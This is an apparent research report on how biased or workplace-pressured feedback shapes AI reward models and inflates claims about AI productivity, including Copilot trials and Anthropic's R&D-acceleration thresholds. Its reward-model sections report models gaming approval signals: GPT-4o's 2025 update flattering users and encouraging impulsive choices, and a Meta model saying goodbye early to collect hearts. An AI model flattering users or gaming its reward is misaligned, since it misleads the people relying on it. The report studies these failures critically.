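They conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because she may believe a mistake that her prompt contains. This bears directly on office feedback, since the claims analyst always rates answers to her own prompts. An outside annotator would not need to please her manager or defend her beliefs, but he also wouldn't know that the summary had left out a deadline.

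A reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern in people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used training set. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in how much jargon they contained. Reward models trained on that dataset disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of these pairs.

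On average across five traits (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), people mildly disliked answers with more of the trait (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model preferred them (+0.36). The models favoured answers with lists in 89.5 percent of test pairs, compared with 65.5 percent for people in the training data. That figure is less worrying than it looks, because the people who judged the test pairs also liked the lists. The study has only 100 pairs per trait, and it can't prove that the imbalance in the training data caused the models' preferences. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a 3-point tilt from pressured ratings would stay at 3 points.

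### Meta's training on hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta trained a model directly on users' reactions to its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can attach a heart to a message, but only about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

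| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye early. In one exchange, a user kept typing gibberish and the most heavily trained version kept wishing him a fantastic day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

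No employer is known to have pressured these users, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat. The experiment is relevant because a model learned from the circumstances in which people approved, as well as from what they approved of. If office workers gave most of their thumbs-ups to documents their managers would see, a model could learn to make everything it writes look like a document for a manager.

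Han and colleagues checked their reward model in two ways, and a mandate would undermine both. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts users gave. But a reward model trained on clicks made under pressure could predict future clicks made under pressure just as well. The researchers also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Coming back suggests that someone likes a product when they use it at home, but workers under a quota come back whether or not they like it.

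Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, decided against using thumbs-ups as a direct reward. They found that users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the reward model learned to score long answers above clarifying questions. People also tended to give thumbs-ups at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could predict reactions from the kind of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

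The last of these problems closely resembles the effect of uneven pressure. If staff gave unusually generous ratings to slide decks because their managers had asked for AI-made slides, a reward model could learn to favor slides in general and learn less about what makes one deck better than another. Meta limited the harm from such quirks by using the thumbs-up model only to help select training examples.

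### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of user approval misdirecting a model, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI said this kind of signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The new signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem.

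Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argues that OpenAI gave user satisfaction too much weight and so trained the model to please people immediately. OpenAI was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment and listing fresher data and the use of memory among the other changes. It published no test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although nobody had specifically flagged sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new model. OpenAI later said it had made "the wrong call" by releasing the model on the strength of these results despite the testers' concerns.

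OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, it also promised to let more users try models before release. More testers of the same kind would not have helped much, since the existing testers had liked the update.

Sycophancy has since declined, at least by OpenAI's measurements. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, gives figures for a later model, GPT-5. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. It is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from changes to how OpenAI uses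 ratings.

According to an Anthropic study quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog in May 2026, Claude was also sycophantic, in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance and in 25 percent of those about relationships. Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared.

OpenAI doesn't mention employers in its account of the episode, and the users who liked the flattering model seem to have liked it sincerely. The episode is therefore evidence that approval can misdirect training, but not that workplace pressure has done so. Pressure could make such a mistake harder to notice. OpenAI spent two days watching early use, including user feedback, and knew by the end of the weekend that the update had gone wrong. If those users had been workers with reasons to praise the tool, OpenAI would have received fewer complaints.

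### How far other safeguards dilute the effect

A developer could reply that pressured ratings are a small part of a long process, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a tenth of all ratings come from firms with mandates and the pressure rate there is 0.4, so q is 0.04 overall. If 70 percent of users honestly approve of the worse of two answers, uneven pressure can put that answer ahead only if honest approval of the better one is less than 1.2 points higher.

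That calculation assumes that pressured ratings are spread evenly over everything people ask. But people almost always write quarterly compliance reports for work. For tasks like that, most of the ratings could come from people at work, and the share given under pressure could be many times the overall average. Unpressured ratings would then dilute the pressured ones less for compliance reports than for requests like recipes, which people mostly make outside work.

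Other reward signals help most when they come from an independent check of the answer. If an automatic test shows that a piece of code fails, a few generous thumbs-ups shouldn't outweigh the failure. But when the other signals barely distinguish between two answers, even lightly weighted user ratings can determine which one scores higher. If user ratings have a weight of 0.1 and everything else has 0.9, one extra point from pressured users outweighs any disadvantage of less than 0.11 points on the rest. Such close calls are common in office writing, because there is no test for whether a summary has the right emphasis.

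The other signals may share the bias. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, their five reward models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6 percent. If pressured workers also favour confident text that will impress a manager, adding such a reward model reinforces their preference instead of diluting it.

Filtering works better on vague feedback than on false praise. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' reactions only when they contain a clear verdict. It discards silence, hedging and thanks for the effort, which would remove some of the politeness in office conversations. But a worker who is trying to sound enthusiastic will probably give a clear verdict, which would pass the filter. *WildReward* (2026) describes how to build a reward model from users' follow-up messages. Under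 its instructions, "Great point!" followed by a related question counts as strong positive evidence. When a message is unclear, the labeller can judge the quality of the answer instead. Such an independent check would be more useful on the enthusiastic messages.

Evaluations before release can catch a biased reward if they measure the right thing, which OpenAI's did not in April 2025. Nie and colleagues found a more general warning sign after version 12 of one of Meta's chat models performed badly in a live test, where the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. A reward model trained on data from ordinary users had scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but one trained on data from internal testing had done so in only 43.7 percent. Meta now treats a large disagreement between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65 percent, as a sign that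 training has gone too far.

A developer could use the same method to look for workplace pressure, by fitting one reward model to ratings from business users and another to judgements from people with no employer to please. The comparison would be less useful if the second group were annotators who also worked under strain or quotas. The two models could also differ because people at work want different things from an assistant.

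Together, these safeguards should keep pressured ratings from doing much damage where a developer can check answers objectively and gives user ratings little weight. They are less effective for summaries, slides and reports for managers, because the quality of such work is harder to check and more of the ratings are likely to come from people required to use AI. The extent of the damage is unknown, since no developer has published a comparison of models trained with and without pressured ratings.

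Correcting a biased reward model is possible but risky. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their models on extra examples in which the answer with more jargon, flattery or padding was marked as worse, but the models' rate of disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Fein and colleagues reduced biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer, but this was less effective against sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style. They also found that several recent reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Similarly, a developer who marked down polish because they thought office workers overrated polished summaries could end up penalising summaries that were both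 polished and complete.

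## Self-reported gains and testimonials in policy claims

Workers' accounts of AI also influence people who don't train models. The claims analyst's statement that Copilot saves her an hour a day might persuade another insurer to buy it. A government can average thousands of statements like hers, multiply the average by the size of its workforce and announce how much AI will save taxpayers.

### From a survey answer to a budget

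Suppose a ministry gives an AI assistant to its 10,000 office staff and asks how much time it saves them. The average answer is 30 minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that comes to 110 hours per person, or 1.1 million hours for the ministry. If an hour of staff time costs £20, the ministry can announce a saving of £22 million a year:

annual saving = (minutes per day ÷ 60) × working days × staff × hourly cost

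The formula multiplies its inputs, so an error in the minutes changes the total by the same proportion. Suppose a fifth of the staff have managers who are keen on AI, and those staff each add half an hour to their honest answer. The average rises from 24 minutes to 30, making the ministry's figure 25 percent higher than the £17.6 million that honest answers would have produced.

The effect on the ministry's decision can be even larger. People don't turn every saved minute into extra work, so suppose half the saved time goes to something useful. The benefit is then £11 million according to the survey and £8.8 million in reality. If licences, training and support cost £10 million, the ministry expects to gain £1 million but loses £1.2 million.

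### The UK government's Copilot trial

From September 30 to December 31, 2024, twelve UK government organisations gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day.

That number came from one survey question. Towards the end of the trial, the service asked participants to choose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and received 7,115 survey responses. To calculate the average, it used the midpoint of each range but counted everyone in the top range as saving 60 minutes. This cap probably lowered the average, since some of those people may have meant two hours. But the scale had no option for losing time, so someone whom Copilot slowed down by ten minutes a day could only choose "none or less than 5 minutes".

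About 36 percent of licence holders responded, and they were probably keener users than the rest. Only 2 percent of respondents said they hadn't used Copilot, whereas Microsoft's dashboard showed that about a fifth of licence holders went a month without using it. If non-respondents saved half as much time as respondents, the average saving for all 20,000 would be about 18 minutes.

The service describes no quota or penalty, so there is no evidence that anyone forced participants to praise Copilot. It does say that the trial was part of a government initiative to increase AI adoption, and that getting people to use the tool took substantial effort. It collected the answers centrally but doesn't say whether managers could see them. Participants who hoped to keep their licences also had a reason to report large savings. They knew the trial would end, and 82 percent said they would not want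 to go back to working without Copilot.

The service cautioned readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research, and said it could not identify how people had spent the time they saved. Public statements about the trial were less careful. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said AI tools "are saving civil servants time every day", according to ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks*. Microsoft described the result as less time on admin and "more time delivering what matters". Participants had reported spending more time on strategic work, but nobody had verified those reports. Microsoft also promoted a webinar, *Unlocking Government Productivity with AI*, in which it would present the findings with the government team behind the trial.

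One conversion made the claim smaller. The service calculated that 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days a year, which Microsoft called "almost 2 weeks". The total is only correct if those are working days, and 13 working days is more than two and a half working weeks.

*UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reported the trial's result alongside the government's target of £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector. The trial can't support a figure that large. Even if all of the UK's roughly six million public sector workers saved 26 minutes a day, and each hour was worth £25, the total would be less than £15 billion a year. Many of them are nurses, teachers and others who spend little of the day writing documents, so most of the £45 billion would have to come from something else.

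### What one department found when it watched people work

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own evaluation. It gave about 70 percent of the licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), draws mainly on diaries in which 300 people recorded each task they used Copilot for during one week in November.

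The department picked some participants at random, which should have reduced the influence of enthusiasts. But these participants were about half as likely as volunteers to return a diary, and only 18 percent of the diaries came from them. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how satisfied they were, though with only about 54 diaries from the random group, the department could easily have missed a moderate difference.

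The evaluation team could identify the people who wrote the diaries because it used the diaries to choose whom to interview. There is no sign that line managers saw the diaries. The interviews found that people were less likely to use Copilot if their colleagues or managers were hesitant about it, which is the opposite of how a mandate would influence them.

For each task, participants recorded in the diary how long the work took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. They also recorded whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If the output went unused or the task was extra, the department counted the time spent as a loss. This reduced the average saving per task from 1.5 hours to 1.3 for drafting documents and from 2 hours to 0.6 for data analysis. For generating images, an apparent saving of 1.5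 hours became a loss of half an hour.

The adjustment may go too far because it treats every extra task as worthless. An analysis that nobody would otherwise have had time for might improve a decision. But without the adjustment, someone who makes ten unnecessary pictures appears to save the department 15 hours.

The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it. An analyst then scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

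| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The observed sessions included so few people that one unusually skilled participant could change an average a lot, and the department treats the results only as a supplement to the diaries. Still, they suggest which self-reports deserve the most doubt. In the diaries, people reported saving time on data analysis and were satisfied with Copilot in at least 74 percent of those tasks. In the observed sessions, Copilot users were slower at data analysis and made more mistakes. They made slides faster but less accurately, which would have looked like a success in a survey that covered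 only time.

Usage records provide another check. The department's users averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If they were typical, each action would have had to save about 23 minutes to produce the government-wide figure of 26 minutes a day. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but tidying up an email wouldn't. The people who answered the government-wide survey probably used Copilot more than the average licence holder, which would reduce the time each action had to save.

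The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive, and colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. It had collected little data on productivity, so this doesn't show that Copilot had no effect. Still, two parts of the same government reached noticeably different conclusions about the same product in the same three months, and the department that had looked at the work was more cautious.

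### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge their productivity when no employer is involved. Developers in METR's 2025 trial were 19 percent slower with AI but believed it had sped them up, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points on average. On a job that would take two hours without AI, a developer who was wrong by that much would report saving about 25 minutes when they had actually lost 23. An anonymous survey would have contained the same mistake, because the developers had misjudged the effect rather than been coerced into exaggerating it.

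The trial tested tools from early 2025, and its results no longer describe current ones. In February 2026, METR published results from a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

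METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, mainly because more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Participants also held back some tasks, which biased the estimate downward too. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Some developers abandoned tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on one task while AI agents ran on another, and found it hard to record how long each took. METR is redesigning the study, and its published experiments don't give a precise estimate for the tools of late 2026.

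In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, while the medians for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Quoting the speed figure in a policy debate makes AI sound at least one and a half times as useful as quoting a value figure, even though the same people gave both.

METR had few ways to test these answers, but it looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people and questions, so their results don't directly contradict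 each other.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking that its employees answered more accurately because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected. If so, telling people about a common mistake might improve their estimates, at least if they take the research seriously.

### Staff surveys at Anthropic

AI companies survey their own employees too, and some of the answers inform safety decisions. If AI speeds up AI research, each model can help people build a stronger one sooner, which leaves less time to find problems. A government deciding whether to intervene would want to know how large the speedup is.

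In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude for 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers have privileged early access to the latest tools. The respondents were also evaluating their employer's main product.

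In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a much smaller survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of how well models work independently had become too easy to tell the models apart, so it relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

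METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the risk was 1 percent gave the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 percent. The survey opened by telling employees it would help rule in or out a stricter level of safeguards. A table heading then referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged them to make the model sound less capable.

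Five of the 16 initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it.

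Checking unexpected answers is sensible, but Anthropic checked only the ones that implied more risk. If two of the other 11 respondents had also misread the question and given a lower probability as a result, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests and the lack of reports of Opus 4.6 automating research after months of public use.

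Anthropic used a larger staff poll for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, with 130 respondents according to METR. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the resulting claim of a fourfold productivity gain could mean. On a strict reading, Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all AI assistance in exchange for every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour. But an engineer who spends half her day writing code and now writes it four times as fast gets through her whole workload only 1.6 times as fast, so she could honestly report either number.

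The size of a reported gain also depends on which average is used. The forum user wunan relays figures from an Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks) showing that heavy users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean above 3. A few very large answers can raise the mean without changing how much AI helps the typical employee.

Anthropic also relied on its employees' judgement to argue that AI had contributed little to building Mythos Preview. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", as quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. This is compatible with the fourfold claim, because the interviews were about the older models staff had while building Mythos Preview, and the poll was about Mythos Preview itself. But researchers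 may favour their own ideas over a tool's when assigning credit, as enthusiastic users may favour the tool.

Anthropic's employees could therefore overstate or understate their gains. Some may be proud of Claude or have a financial interest in the company's success, which could raise their estimates. They might also answer low, because a high estimate could trigger restrictions that slow their own work or imply that a model did the clever part. None of these surveys provides evidence that Anthropic penalised people for reporting small gains. Assuming that staff exaggerate would be as unsafe as taking their estimates literally.

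### How METR measured Anthropic's acceleration

In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that relied much less on what employees said about their own speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access from August 12 to October 29. METR saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, studied internal data on training and could ask researchers to explain the figures. It also reviewed computing power and staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

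The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR plotted Anthropic's models on it by date and found in its main analysis that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7.

Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, and Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Some coverage also left out the words "on well-specified tasks". The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development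 amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, said only that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a far higher figure, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and colleagues can usually see who added one, so the votes were not anonymous.

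A twelvefold gain for individuals doesn't necessarily contradict a twofold gain for the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, better methods have to contribute three to double the total from two to four.

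Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if the computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of about 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She says this "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 from the polls.

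The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In July, a note by METR (2026) used Anthropic's code output, not self-reports, to estimate researchers' gains. The note includes a guess that overall progress would double once researchers' productivity had risen by about 3.5 times. If that guess is right, Anthropic's staff were exaggerating more than threefold, whereas they were fairly accurate if Cotra is right. The measured doubling fits both views, so it can't show whether staff exaggerated in the polls.

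Estimates based on code output could also be too high, even without any survey data. The July note warns that AI may write longer code than people would, that some of the code may be barely useful, and that researchers may produce it because they enjoy doing so.

METR's assessment still relied on people's judgement to explain the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026 to AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Outsiders can't easily check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's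 reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

Small differences matter here because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. The company crosses it if it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

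Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. An upward bias of 25 percent was enough to turn the imaginary ministry's loss into a gain. For a company at 1.97, an error of less than 2 percent can determine whether it reports meeting the threshold.

### Customer testimonials and advertising rules

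A testimonial usually describes the experience of one person, chosen because that experience was good. During the UK trial, the Government Digital Service gathered "success stories" from participating departments. Microsoft's article about the trial quotes a work coach from the Department for Work and Pensions who used Copilot to help a self-employed customer. The coach may well be right about that case, but there would be 200 people to quote even if only 1 percent of the 20,000 participants had an excellent experience.

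In the claims analyst's case, the vendor and the employer both influence who gives the testimonial. Microsoft would look for a satisfied customer, and her firm would pick an employee it trusted to be positive. The firm might get a discount, early access to new features or just good publicity. She might get only her manager's approval, which could matter more to her than a discount does to the firm.

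US advertising rules deal with some of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) publishes Endorsement Guides that explain how it applies the law against deceptive advertising to endorsements. Under the Guides, an endorsement has to reflect the speaker's honest opinion or experience. The advertiser also needs evidence for any performance claim the endorsement conveys, and a testimonial doesn't count as scientific proof. If most customers wouldn't get the same result, the advertiser should make clear what they can generally expect. So if Microsoft advertised to US consumers that the analyst saved an hour a day, it would need a sound basis for suggesting that other people will save as much, or a clear statement of the typical saving.

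The advertiser must also disclose a connection with the speaker, such as payment or employment, if people wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. A 2024 FTC rule adds possible fines in some cases. It restricts testimonials from a company's managers and employees that don't disclose the relationship, and it forbids companies to offer incentives for customer reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative.

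These rules focus on the relationship between the speaker and the seller, but workplace pressure comes from the buyer. The analyst doesn't work for Microsoft, so the restrictions on insiders don't cover her. If Microsoft gave her firm a discount in return for the story, it should probably disclose that connection. But her firm requiring her to use Copilot is not a payment from Microsoft, and Microsoft may not know that her manager checks her usage. If she didn't believe what she said about the hour, the testimonial would be false, but under the 2024 rule Microsoft would be liable for publishing it only if it knew or should have known it was false.

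The rules' protection for businesses that buy software is also less clear. Both the Guides and the 2024 rule refer to consumers. But the underlying law covers deception in commerce generally, and the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in enforcing it. A small firm misled by a customer story therefore has a reasonable claim to protection. A large insurer with its own procurement department and lawyers has a more doubtful one. In practice, such a buyer would learn more by asking Microsoft how it found the analyst and asking her firm whether she was free to decline.

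### Which claims survive without self-reports

Some policy claims rest only on workers' estimates of their own productivity, but others have separate evidence. The strongest of these is that AI can raise software developers' output. In a study at one company, He and colleagues measured completed work and estimated a gain of 46 percent.

| Claim | Evidence apart from self-reported gains | Does it survive? |
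|---|---|---|
| Most civil servants given Copilot will use it | Microsoft's usage data, with about 80 percent active each month | Yes, but one use a month is enough to count |
| Copilot saves civil servants 26 minutes a day | None | No |
| Copilot speeds up some office tasks | The Department for Business and Trade's observed tasks | Tentatively, for summaries |
| AI can raise developers' output | He and colleagues' records of completed work | Yes, though the size is uncertain |
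| AI makes Anthropic's staff 12 times faster | Code output, which supports a gain but not this number | No |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark scores | Yes, for well-specified tasks and with a wide range |
| AI explains about 80 percent of that acceleration | Partly redacted, and combined with METR's judgement | Only in part |

A claim that doesn't survive scrutiny may still be true. Civil servants could be saving 26 minutes a day, or more. But a finance ministry that cuts a department's budget because of that figure assumes that thousands of people estimated their savings correctly, had no reason to distort their answers and used the time for work that the department would otherwise have paid for.

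Only workers can provide evidence for claims about how work feels. In the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation, neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, though the department compared many groups, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Someone with a hearing disability described being able to take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something, a benefit that a usage log couldn't have recorded.

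## Detecting pressure in usage logs and ratings

An employer's pressure to use AI can leave traces in usage logs and ratings, even though a developer can't observe it directly. Workers under a quota tend to stop using the AI once they reach it, catch up just before the deadline and pad their totals with easy queries. Workers who want to please someone may praise answers they never use. A developer can test for each of these habits, but workers who aren't under pressure can produce most of the same patterns.

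### Too many users at one number

Bunching is an excess of people whose recorded activity is at or just above a required threshold. To look for it, a developer needs each user's monthly total and the name of the customer they work for. The World Bank's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide for researchers, describes the calculation. The researcher chooses the range around the threshold where the excess lies, fits a smooth curve to the counts outside that range, and extends the curve across it to estimate how many people would have been there without the threshold.

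In the invented example below, a developer suspects that a customer has a quota of 200 queries a month. The developer fits a straight line to every row except the three that cover 190 to 219 queries.

| Queries in the month | Users counted | Users expected |
|---|---|---|
| 170–179 | 56 | 56 |
| 180–189 | 52 | 52 |
| 190–199 | 30 | 48 |
| 200–209 | 310 | 44 |
| 210–219 | 58 | 40 |
| 220–229 | 36 | 36 |
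| 230–239 | 32 | 32 |

The excess is the number of users counted at and just above the threshold, minus the number expected:

(310 − 44) + (58 − 40) = 284

The two rows contain 368 people, and the excess of 284 is 77 percent of them, so something is drawing people to 200. The developer still can't tell those 284 people from the 84 who would have been there anyway, and it doesn't yet know whether their queries were useful.

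Only 18 people are missing from the row just below the threshold, so most of the 284 must have come from further away. The method, however, assumes that people move only a short distance. If some of them would have sent 20 queries, or none, without the quota, then the quota also changed the rows that the developer used to fit the curve. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) gives an example in which the method gets the excess wrong even though the curve fits perfectly. Bunching is therefore better for detecting a quota than for calculating how much use to subtract.

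A spike can also have causes other than pressure. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (2022) measures how salaries cluster at round numbers, and users who can see a running count might also like to stop at a round number. A subscription that allows 200 messages a month would also produce a spike at 200, but hardly anyone would be above it.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, had to separate the effect of a real threshold from that of round numbers in Colombian public purchasing. Officials can use a quick procedure with few formalities for purchases up to a limit, which depends on the agency's budget. The limit moves every January with the minimum wage, while round numbers stay fixed. The researchers found 49,631 more purchases just below the limit than a smooth curve predicted. The excess disappeared when they used the previous year's limit instead.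 Purchases also clustered at each agency's own limit and not at those of agencies with larger or smaller budgets.

A developer can make the same comparison between customers. If the spike at 200 appears at one company but not at others on the same subscription, that company probably has a rule. If the spike later moves to 100, the rule has probably changed. Gong and colleagues used the spike to check which quota each branch of MedTech Corp was really enforcing. A small bump remained near 200 even after the quota fell, so people may keep working to an old quota out of habit.

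The result also depends on the researcher's choice of curve and range. Across 80 combinations, the Colombian excess varied from about 42,000 to 59,000 purchases. All of these are clearly excesses, but a developer with only a few hundred users at each customer could get a much less stable estimate. A leaderboard may not produce any bunching, because it has no threshold.

### Surges before a deadline

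A developer can use query dates to check whether people rush to use AI at the end of a month or a contest. If use were steady, the last five workdays of a 20-workday month would contain 25 percent of the queries. A share of 40 percent, 1.6 times the expected level, would suggest that the end of the month matters to users.

A surge in AI use at the end of the month may come from users' ordinary work rather than from a quota. Accountants close the books then, and a sales team may write most of its reports. The developer should therefore compare the surge with the same days in months before the quota began, or with month-end use at similar companies that have no quota.

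Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño made this kind of comparison for a Colombian law. For four months before a presidential election, the law bans most direct contracts, which an agency awards without competition. They compared election years with the same weeks in other years. In the two weeks before the ban, agencies signed about three times as many direct contracts as would otherwise be expected. But from eight weeks before the ban began to 30 weeks after it began, the net change was indistinguishable from zero. Officials may mostly have signed contracts early that they would have signed anyway. An office worker who saves her real questions for the last week of the month would also create a surge, so a surge alone doesn't show that the queries were pointless.

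### Repeated and off-task queries

A developer that can read the queries can look for padding directly. The simplest check is to count exact repeats, as Gong and colleagues did. To find reworded repeats, the developer can convert each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and flag pairs of queries whose embeddings are closer than a chosen limit.

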